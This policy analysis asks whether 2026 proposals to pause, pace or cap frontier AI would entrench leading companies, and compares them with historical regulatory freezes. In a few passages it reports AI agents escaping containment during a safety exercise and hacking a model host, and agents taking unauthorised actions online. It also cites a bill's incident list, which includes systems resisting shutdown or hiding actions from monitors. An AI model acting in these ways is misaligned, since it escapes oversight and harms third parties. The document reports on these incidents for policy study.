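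The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* defines as AI that would surpass people in nearly all mental domains. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

This is also a cap, but a very high one. If superintelligence starts at 200 points and the leader gains 50 a year, the leader can continue for two years before the rule stops it. By then the follower is at 130 and needs another 2.8 years to catch up. Entrants might benefit eventually, if they could stay in business that long and if someone could tell when a system had reached 200.

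### Asking for a brake

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, argued that AI was starting to speed up AI research. The company's model, Claude, was contributing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase, as Quartz (2026) reported, and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

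A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the document as an initiative to pause frontier development, though with strict limits. Anthropic wanted the option of a pause but would use it only under an agreement among several laboratories in several countries, with a way to verify that each had stopped.

The effect on competition would depend on who joined. If the leader refused to stop until the follower at 80 stopped too, the gap between them would stay the same. If the leader paused alone because it thought the follower too weak to matter, the follower could keep training and catch up in less than ten months, although the leader might abandon the pause when it saw that happening.

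"Pacing the Frontier", a statement released on 28 July and signed by 1,224 employees of AI companies by the next day, asks for even less. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text, whose only request is for the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the tools were for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also points out.

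The signatories didn't have to agree on when to use the tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. The statement contains no threshold, list of companies or rule for followers, so it is too vague to match to any case in the capability example. Tools for checking what large data centres are doing could enforce a cap or a freeze equally well. OpenAI said in its endorsement that it hoped to develop the tools with other laboratories and "the open-source community", which might give some entrants a say in the design.

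In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. The lawmakers wanted a slowdown now but left the pace to the companies. If the participating companies all slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead over the others, while a trailing company outside the agreement could gain on all of them.

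### Slowing down without stopping

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 pause would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

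His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
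2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down directly, and the outline of the plan doesn't specify a speed. The effect on a follower depends on whether it counts as a frontier company. If the leader starts at 100 points and may gain only 10 a year, an exempt follower that starts at 80 narrows the gap from 20 points to between 5 and 11 in a year. If both may gain only 10 points, the gap stays at 20. If both may gain only 10 percent, it widens to 22, because 10 percent of 100 is more than 10 percent of 80.

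Amodei says a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may only mean that no company would lose out by being careful while its rivals raced. But if everyone keeps their current position, those who are behind will stay behind.

The heads of three rival companies replied on social media the same day. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, all agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Their replies are too vague to classify, because agreeing to a slowdown doesn't settle how much, from when or for whom, and a social media post doesn't bind anybody.

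Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

The speed limit would probably affect the leader first, because the company with the best AI has the most to gain from letting it do the research. If the limit held the leader to 25 points a year instead of 50, the follower would still be 20 points behind after a year, compared with 45 in an unrestricted race. So this kind of limit could stop a lead from growing without shrinking it.

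Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but keep its controls on chip exports, which would further restrict followers in China. In Gan's model, if a chip shortage halved a follower's own research, the follower would need 26 months instead of 19 to catch a leader that had stopped. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so controls that slow those companies could also leave start-ups elsewhere with weaker models to build on.

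Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions. These policies could make AI companies more careful, but small companies would find it harder than large ones to keep up with many different state laws.

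### A kill switch for large companies

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that the Department of Homeland Security could order "a slow down or shutdown" of an AI system capable of catastrophic harm. In the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), these orders apply to existing systems. A company might have to cut off users, run the system more slowly, disable one of its abilities or switch it off. Nothing in the bill directly prevents the company from training a successor.

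The bill would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A start-up could therefore spend $1 billion on training and remain exempt until it had substantial sales. The $100 million threshold also uses current cloud prices, so if the price of computing halves, a company can use twice as much before the rule applies. This avoids one weakness of a fixed computation threshold.

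On the other hand, the bill could cover companies that don't build frontier models. A business that sells a coding tool based on somebody else's model might qualify once the tool brings in $500 million a year. The figures may also change, because Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, a requirement that helps entrants, but also national security and how a developer distributes its model's weights. A company that offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

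The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Such incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would apply only to the company involved. If that company were the leader, it would lose sales while its rivals kept theirs, but it could keep its lead in capability by continuing to train. The example includes no case quite like this.

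The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which could be a large gap. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI could argue that such an event was part of a test. The department could answer that the bill describes adversarial tests as occurring in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

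A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could pay the fines for almost seven years out of one year's revenue, so the largest incumbents could most easily afford to disobey. The bill, H.R. 9917, is in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

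### A ban, a pause and a freeze on buildings

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI development". The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

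*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives no numerical threshold for advanced development. It is too vague to show whether the pause would be a freeze, covering everyone trying to reach the frontier, or a cap, covering only models better than today's best.

Its definition of superintelligence is more detailed and broad. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The best models of late 2026 already outperform most people in many fields, so the first part of the definition might cover products already on sale.

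The new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, which would affect competition. With the line at 90 points, the leader would have to destroy its 100-point model, the opposite of grandfathering, while the follower could keep improving from 80 to 90. With the line at 70, both would lose their models, and the leader's remaining advantages would be its money, chips and staff. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

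An earlier Sanders bill would come much closer to grandfathering. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the Senate in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would also cover upgrades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

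This plan would stop the construction of new data centres without restricting any models. Incumbents could keep using their existing data centres, including for training. A company like Reflection AI, which depends on large computing agreements, could run short of computing power if its suppliers hadn't yet built the capacity. The leaders would also lose out, because they have the most ambitious construction plans. Still, a follower can't easily replace computing power that nobody is allowed to build, so in the example this rule would resemble a race in which the follower is limited to the chips it can already get.

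### Audits with no pause

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

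Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which may be why people confuse it with a pacing agreement. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. But an auditor can check that a company follows its own procedures without slowing its training, so the Accord corresponds to no pause in the capability example.

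For now, the direct costs of the audits fall on incumbents, because the signatories pay for them and other developers can ignore them. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the Accord leaves room for later legislation, which could change this. If Congress required the same audits of every developer, the requirement would favour the largest companies, like the $50 million licence.

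### Who decides when to restart

Most of these proposals leave some person or body to decide later when the restrictions end, and that decision could influence who wins. Under the data-centre bill, only a new law expressly ending the moratorium could lift it. If Congress couldn't agree on one, existing data centres might keep their advantage for years. Their owners would also have a reason to lobby for delay, provided they had enough capacity for their own needs.

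Under the Sanders and Casar plan, a regulator would have to write rules and set up reviews before development could resume. The order of those reviews could matter as much as the length of the pause. If the regulator spent three months on each company and began with the leader, the leader could restart three months before the follower. At 50 points a year, that head start would be worth 12.5 points. Reviewing all the companies at once, or starting with those furthest behind, would avoid giving the leader this advantage.

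A company that received an order under the Kill Switch Act would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company with little cash might run out of money before winning its case.

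The proposals compare as follows on the points that matter most to an entrant:

| Proposal | Whom it binds, and above what level | May followers catch up? | How it ends and who decides | Protection for competition | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All laboratories, above GPT-4 | Yes, up to GPT-4 | After at least six months; laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | None | Cap at 100 |
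| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Everyone, at superintelligence | Yes, but late | Scientific consensus and public support; no named judge | None | Cap far above 100 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Laboratories that join a verified agreement | Only if they stay outside it | Left to the agreement | None in the condition itself | Freeze or cap, depending on who joins |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody yet | Doesn't say | Doesn't say | None | Too vague |
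| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Companies with $500 million in revenue from systems that took over $100 million of computing | Yes | Homeland Security, with appeal to a court | Revenue threshold; annual review of the burden on small firms | None; it stops the use of one company's system |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Everyone doing "advanced" development | Depends on what "advanced" means | When a new regulator has rules and reviews | None in the summary | Freeze or cap; too vague to say |
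| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies, at no stated speed | Only if exempt, or allowed to go faster | Companies and governments together | Aims to preserve "commercial advantage" | Leader slows, or all slow together |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Anyone building a data centre | Harder without new chips | A new act of Congress | None in the moratorium clause | Race with computing power frozen |
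| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that volunteered | Yes, if they can keep up | Nothing to end | Leaves other companies alone | No pause |

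## What freezes and new rules did to competition in other industries

The data-centre bill would stop new construction but let existing sites keep running. American regulators once did much the same with television stations, and the networks that did best in those years led the industry for decades. Other rules have had weaker effects on competition, and at least one caused incumbents to lose part of their business.

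### Television from 1948 to 1952

In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped processing applications for new television stations. It had granted 107 licences and had about 700 more applications waiting, but stations were interfering with each other's signals and there weren't enough channels for everyone. The FCC meant the pause to be short, but it lasted until 1952.

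Companies that already had licences could finish building their stations and keep broadcasting. During the freeze, only 24 cities had two or more stations, about 40 had one, and Denver had none. Meanwhile, the number of American homes with a television rose from under a million to about 15 million. The owner of a city's only station gained nearly all of that city's new viewers, and local businesses that wanted to advertise on television had to buy time from that owner.

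The freeze also affected the four national networks, NBC, CBS, ABC and DuMont, which relied on local stations, called affiliates, to show their programmes. In a city with one station, all four wanted the same evening hours. NBC and CBS usually got the best slots because they had more popular programmes and had worked with many of the station owners in radio. DuMont, which belonged to a manufacturer of television sets, had no radio network. Its affiliates increased from 32 in 1949 to about 200 in 1954, but many of them took most of their programmes from another network.

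The FCC's plan for ending the freeze kept channels scarce. Television Digest (1951) counted the commercial channels the plan proposed in the VHF band, the only band most sets could receive. The plan gave 188 cities one channel, 93 cities two, 19 cities three and eight cities more than three. A third network could therefore have its own VHF station in at most 27 of these 308 cities, and a fourth in at most eight. Critics called this a "two-network monopoly". The FCC answered that DuMont's alternative plan suited the networks but would waste channels.

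DuMont wanted four VHF channels in each of the largest markets. It feared that it would otherwise have to depend on stations in the newer UHF band, which would take time to develop (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1952). Viewers needed a converter or a new set to receive UHF, and many of the early UHF stations failed. DuMont closed in 1956.

ABC went through the same freeze and survived. It owned five stations, the most the FCC allowed, and got new money by merging with a cinema chain in 1953. DuMont owned three stations and couldn't buy more, because the FCC also counted two that belonged to Paramount, its part-owner. Television Digest reported that when the FCC proposed limiting stations' choice of network programmes, some broadcasters objected that ABC and DuMont couldn't always deliver the programmes stations asked for. The freeze hurt DuMont, but these other problems might have been enough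 to put it out of business.

New stations were also slow to arrive after the freeze. An estimate in Television Digest (1952) put the backlog at 1,000 or more applications, many of which would need hearings, and the FCC had seven examiners. If half the applications needed a hearing, each examiner would have had about 71 of them. No lasting fourth network appeared until Fox in 1986. A freeze of three and a half years can't explain a gap that long, so the channel plan probably did more lasting damage.

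### Hospitals owned by doctors

Congress froze a smaller group of competitors in 2010 through the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare. New hospitals owned by doctors could no longer bill Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, for patients those doctors referred. Few hospitals can survive without that income. The law exempted doctor-owned hospitals that had a Medicare agreement by the end of 2010, but generally barred them from adding operating rooms, procedure rooms or licensed beds.

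The number of physician-owned hospitals grew from 67 in the early 2000s to about 250 by 2010, according to *Reconsidering the Ban on Physician-Owned Hospitals to Combat Consolidation* (Mandelberg, Smith and colleagues, 2024). An 18-month moratorium that ended in June 2005 hadn't stopped the growth, though it covered only specialty hospitals and exempted projects already in development. The 2010 restrictions had no end date. Hospital lobbies won them in negotiations where they also accepted $155 billion in cuts to public payments over ten years. Chip Kahn, who led the lobby for investor-owned hospitals, later said, "If we hadn't been there, history might have been different." One of Mandelberg's co-authors was president of the American Medical Association, which wants the ban repealed, but Kahn lobbied for the other side.

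Elizabeth Plummer and William Wempe of Texas Christian University studied what happened in Texas, which had about 40 percent of the country's doctor-owned hospitals. Their figures, which appear in HealthExec's *Study*, a news report on their work, show a rush to open before the deadline and then a collapse:

| Period | New doctor-owned hospitals in Texas | Per year | Share of all new for-profit hospitals |
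|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | 64 | 10.7 | 66% |
| 2010 | 20 | 20 | 83% |
| 2011–2013 | 9 | 3 | 41% |

Comparing 2010 with later years overstates the effect, because some of the doctor-owned hospitals that opened in 2010 would otherwise have opened later. But an average of only 7.3 a year opened from 2010 to 2013, about a third less than before. The shares imply that about 5.5 other new for-profit hospitals opened a year before 2010 and 4.3 a year after it. So other for-profit newcomers did not appear to make up for the lost openings, and the much larger drop among doctor-owned hospitals is hard to explain by the weak economy alone.

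The new doctor-owned hospitals tried to operate without Medicare and Medicaid, and by June 2016 all of them had been sold or were in bankruptcy proceedings. At hospitals that were already open, revenue per square foot rose 21 percent and surgeries per operating room rose 16 percent, although Plummer and Wempe worried that some of the extra treatment was unnecessary.

General hospitals, which faced no new limit on their growth, probably benefited most. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived*, a comparison of several countries' hospital systems, notes that the number of doctor-owned hospitals fell "to the advantage of other for-profit hospitals". But only about 4 percent of the country's 6,000 hospitals were doctor-owned, so the ban can't account for much of the national trend towards larger hospital groups. Hospital mergers averaged about 71 a year from 1998 to 2009 and 94 a year from 2010 to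 2015.

Incumbents also resisted these newcomers without help from Congress. Heartland, a doctor-owned surgical hospital near Kansas City, sued local hospitals and insurers in 2005, alleging that they had conspired to keep it out of insurance networks. The insurers it sued covered about 90 percent of the local market. A judge found enough evidence for a trial against all but one of the defendants, and the case was settled. If general hospitals elsewhere could keep newcomers out of insurance networks, some of the hospitals that the law stopped might have failed anyway.

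The hospital lobbies argue that doctor-owned hospitals take the most profitable patients and leave the rest to hospitals that have to treat everyone. The American Hospital Association's *New Study Demonstrates How Physician-owned Hospitals Threaten Patient Care in Rural Communities* (2025) presents the lobbies' own research, which predicts that a new doctor-owned hospital would significantly reduce a rural hospital's margins. Independent evidence is mixed. Fierce Healthcare's *Physician-owned hospitals' negotiated, cash prices lower than nearby facilities, study finds* reports that doctor-owned hospitals charged less than their neighbours but served significantly fewer Medicaid patients and gave less charity care relative to their expenses.

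The ban was still in force in November 2026. Senator James Lankford has introduced a bill to lift it in every Congress since 2017, and has narrowed the latest version to focus on rural areas, according to Church's *Lifting the Ban on Physician-Owned Hospitals with Senator James Lankford*.

### Europe's data protection law

A rule can favour incumbents without exempting them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and applied to both old and new companies, including foreign ones that handled Europeans' data. Companies had to limit the personal data they used and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it. Fines could reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

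Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used throughout 2018 for jobs such as selling advertisements and measuring traffic. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the big vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 percent.

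Leaders can gain share even while losing business, if their rivals lose a larger fraction of theirs. If ten websites each use Google and one small vendor, Google has half of the 20 connections. If one website drops Google and five drop their small vendor, Google has nine of the remaining 14, or 64 percent.

Overall vendor use and concentration returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018. In advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most, vendor use was still 6 percent below its earlier level, and concentration, which had risen by 25 percent, was still 6.3 percent above. Vendor use had been growing before the law, so even after recovering it may have been lower than it would have been without the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, which may have encouraged websites to resume their earlier practices.

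Johnson and colleagues measured which vendors websites used, not what the vendors charged, so the study can't show whether Google and Facebook earned more. Fixed costs also weren't necessarily the cause of the rise in concentration, because websites may have thought that a well-known vendor was better or less likely to get them into legal trouble. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues also found rising concentration in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, using more than 110,000 websites over 18 months. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in which companies' trackers appeared in apps on the UK version of Google's app store.

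The cost of complying mattered more for small app developers. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and cut the number of new apps entering it by 47 percent. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

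Many of the apps that left had few users, so losing them may have mattered little. The drop in new apps is more worrying. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, almost as much as the total number of new apps. If the law had discouraged only bad ideas, the number of successful new apps should have fallen much less.

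The app study has no clean comparison group, because the law affected developers around the world. New apps also became rarer on Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The data end five quarters after the law took effect, and entry had not recovered by then. The study uses a model of the market to predict that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, assuming that entry stays low. Fewer new apps could mean less competition for established ones, but the study doesn't show that a few companies took over the market.

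### When newcomers did well

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would copy genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The voluntary halt lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions.

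Herbert Boyer, one of the eleven, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Biogen followed in 1978 and Amgen in 1980. The safety rules that replaced the halt even gave Genentech an advantage in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team that wanted to use a natural human gene had to work in a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, an approach the American rules restricted much less, and succeeded in 1978.

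Incumbents didn't necessarily lose, though, since Genentech licensed its insulin to Eli Lilly, which already dominated the American insulin market. The halt is also weak evidence about entrenchment, because no company was selling anything made with recombinant DNA in 1974, so none had customers to keep while its rivals waited.

Television offers a better example of a rule that hurt incumbents. In 1970 the FCC adopted rules that barred NBC, CBS and ABC from owning a share of the programmes that outside studios made for them, and from selling reruns to local stations in the United States. CBS spun off its rerun business as Viacom, which bought CBS three decades later. The rules applied only to networks with more than 15 hours of prime-time programmes a week. Fox stayed under that limit in its early years, so its parent company could run a network and keep selling reruns.

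Small producers benefited less than Fox. They had relied on the networks to share the cost of shows that might fail, and prime-time production became more concentrated in large studios while the rules were in force. The networks also lost viewers to cable television in those years, for reasons that had little to do with reruns. The FCC dropped the rules in the 1990s.

### What goes with entrenchment

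| Case | Did the rule exempt incumbents? | Could newcomers get permission? | Cost of entering or complying | How long the rule lasted | Effect on incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television freeze | Yes | No, and few channels afterwards | High | Three and a half years, followed by a lasting channel plan | Strong, for decades |
| Doctor-owned hospitals | Yes, and general hospitals faced no limit | Only without most public insurance income | High | Since 2010, with no end date | Local protection from new rivals |
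| GDPR | No | No permission needed | High for small developers | Since 2018, with no end date | More share for the biggest web vendors, mostly for months |
| Recombinant DNA halt | No | Nobody could do the experiments | Low compared with the others | About seven months | No industry to protect |
| Limits on TV networks | No, it bound only them | No permission needed | Low for newcomers | About two decades | Lost the rerun business |

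The television case combined grandfathering with a scarce licence, so it can't show how much each contributed. The hospital case suggests that grandfathering alone gives limited protection if the exempt companies can't expand. Existing doctor-owned hospitals avoided new competitors of their own kind, but general hospitals, which the rule didn't restrict, could keep growing and gained the most.

How long incumbents keep an advantage seems to depend on how long newcomers lack something they need, whether or not the original rule is still in force. The GDPR is still in force, but most of its effect on web vendors was gone within about seven months. The shortage of television channels continued after the temporary freeze ended. The moratorium on doctor-owned hospitals that expired in 2005 also fits this pattern, because growth over the decade was strong despite it.

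The effect of high fixed costs is harder to judge. They reduced the number of new apps, but large vendors also gained because websites were cautious about which suppliers to trust. Five cases are too few to separate such causes, and people who study the history of regulation may tend to pick cases where something went badly wrong.

### Would a cap on frontier AI be similar?

A cap would stop the leading AI companies first, whereas the television freeze stopped newcomers and let existing stations operate. The freeze more closely resembles the data-centre bill, except that the limited resource would be computing power instead of channels. A leader under a cap could still gain customers while its rivals caught up, as existing stations gained viewers during the freeze. But AI customers can switch to another model, an option that viewers in a city with only one station didn't have.

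The hospital ban is further from a cap, because it restricted a group of challengers and left most of the incumbents alone. In the earlier example, a similar rule would hold the follower at 80 points while the leader went on to 150. The gap after a year would be 70 points, compared with 45 without any rule. None of the main AI proposals would do this, though a licence that only the leaders could obtain would come close.

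The GDPR's effects would be more relevant if a cap came with mandatory tests and paperwork for everyone. Small developers might then drop products or never launch them. Business customers might also choose a well-known supplier because it seemed legally safer, even if a smaller one had passed the same tests. A clear cap with no duties for companies well below it would avoid much of this.

The scientists who stopped their experiments in 1974 resemble AI researchers who want to pause their own work, but the scientists had no revenue to protect and needed far less equipment. In one respect, the limits on television networks are the closest match to a cap. They restricted the biggest companies but let a challenger grow until it reached a threshold, as the revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act would. Large studios and a wealthy new network did better than small producers under those limits, so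 a cap on AI might favor well-funded followers over start-ups.

None of these rules limited how good an incumbent's main product could be. NBC could keep improving its programmes, and Google its advertising tools. These cases are therefore of little help in predicting how quickly customers would leave an AI leader whose rivals had caught up.

A cap could also work more like the television freeze if it grandfathered existing models. Suppose the limit is 100 points, but the leader may keep selling a 115-point model it finished before the rule began. Followers could then reach only 100, and the leader would have the better product for as long as the cap lasted.

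## Evidence from the AI market, including the training pauses of 2026

Anthropic, a smaller company, caught up with OpenAI even though no cap held OpenAI back. In 2026, both companies temporarily stopped some of their own training. The AI market offers some evidence on how secure a lead is, and a little on what happens when leaders pause.

### A challenger that grew faster

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in the first months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in about 16 months even if OpenAI started with four times as much revenue.

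Karpf (2026), who opposes letting Anthropic's chief executive set the pace, judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race by September. Anthropic had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public.

So OpenAI's lead was not secure against Anthropic. But Anthropic was already an established competitor, with about six years in business and its own frontier models. A few leading companies can change rank even when no new company enters the market.

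Entering the AI market takes a lot of money. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised $81 billion. That is about two-fifths of the $200 billion that the largest AI computing sites may soon cost. A start-up that raised $2 billion would have a fortieth of what Anthropic raised. Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computing power, which helps the company earn more revenue. He also expects fierce competition from open-source models to hold prices below what AI is worth to customers, which would slow the flywheel.

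OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, says competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition among three or four very rich companies gives customers a choice, but it does less for a start-up that wants to compete with them.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from Raschka's 93 days to the eight to ten months found on private tests. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that US companies usually stay within a few months of each other and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year, according to ABC News. He had a reason to stress how close his rivals were, because he was arguing that a six-week delay at his own company was "substantial", but the outside estimates cover much the same range.

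A six-week pause is 45 percent of a 93-day lead, about a third of a four-month lead and about 15 percent of a nine-month lead. How much a leader gives up by pausing depends on which test best reflects what customers need.

Some customers don't need the best model. House committee chairs published a report in November 2026 on American firms adopting Chinese models, and these firms have presumably decided that a model a few months behind is good enough. The leaders' hold on the market may therefore be weaker than their lead on tests suggests. But Chinese models also compete with those of start-ups, and some beat Reflection AI's Beam at command-line work.

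### Are the leaders pulling away?

A three-month lag is more worrying if the leaders are speeding up and the followers aren't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

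According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

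Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

People who think racing entrenches the leading AI companies expect something like this, with AI doing more and more of the research. But the leaders extend their lead only if AI speeds up their research more than everyone else's, and METR's assessment covered one company, so it can't show whether that is happening.

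The lag of open-weight models allows a rough check. Suppose a follower was three months behind the leader in the autumn of 2025 and kept to the old pace for a year, while the leader went 1.9 times as fast. The follower would make 12 months of progress. The leader started three months ahead, so it would need only nine months' worth of progress at the old pace to reach the same level, which would take it 4.7 months. The follower would therefore end the year 7.3 months behind. If the leader went 1.4 times as fast, the lag would be 5.6 months.

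On 3 December, open-weight models lagged the leading closed model by about three months, so open-weight developers have probably sped up too. This check is crude because the two measurements use different tests and the leading closed model may not be Anthropic's. The eight-to-ten-month gap on private tests would fit a growing lead better, but a single measurement can't show that the lead grew.

The leaders may also be further ahead than their public models suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic is right, it knows things that would help its followers. In Gan's model, a follower at 80 points that learns mostly from the leader takes 19 months to catch up once the leader has stopped at 100. If secrecy halved the rate at which the follower learns, catching up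 would take 26 months, the same as if a chip shortage had halved the follower's own research.

Outsiders can also learn late what the leaders have. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators found it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The public heard this assessment nearly four months after 15 July, a longer delay than the 93-day lag.

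### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Both companies halted training in the summer of 2026 after AI agents they were testing took unauthorised actions online. Neither halt covered everything.

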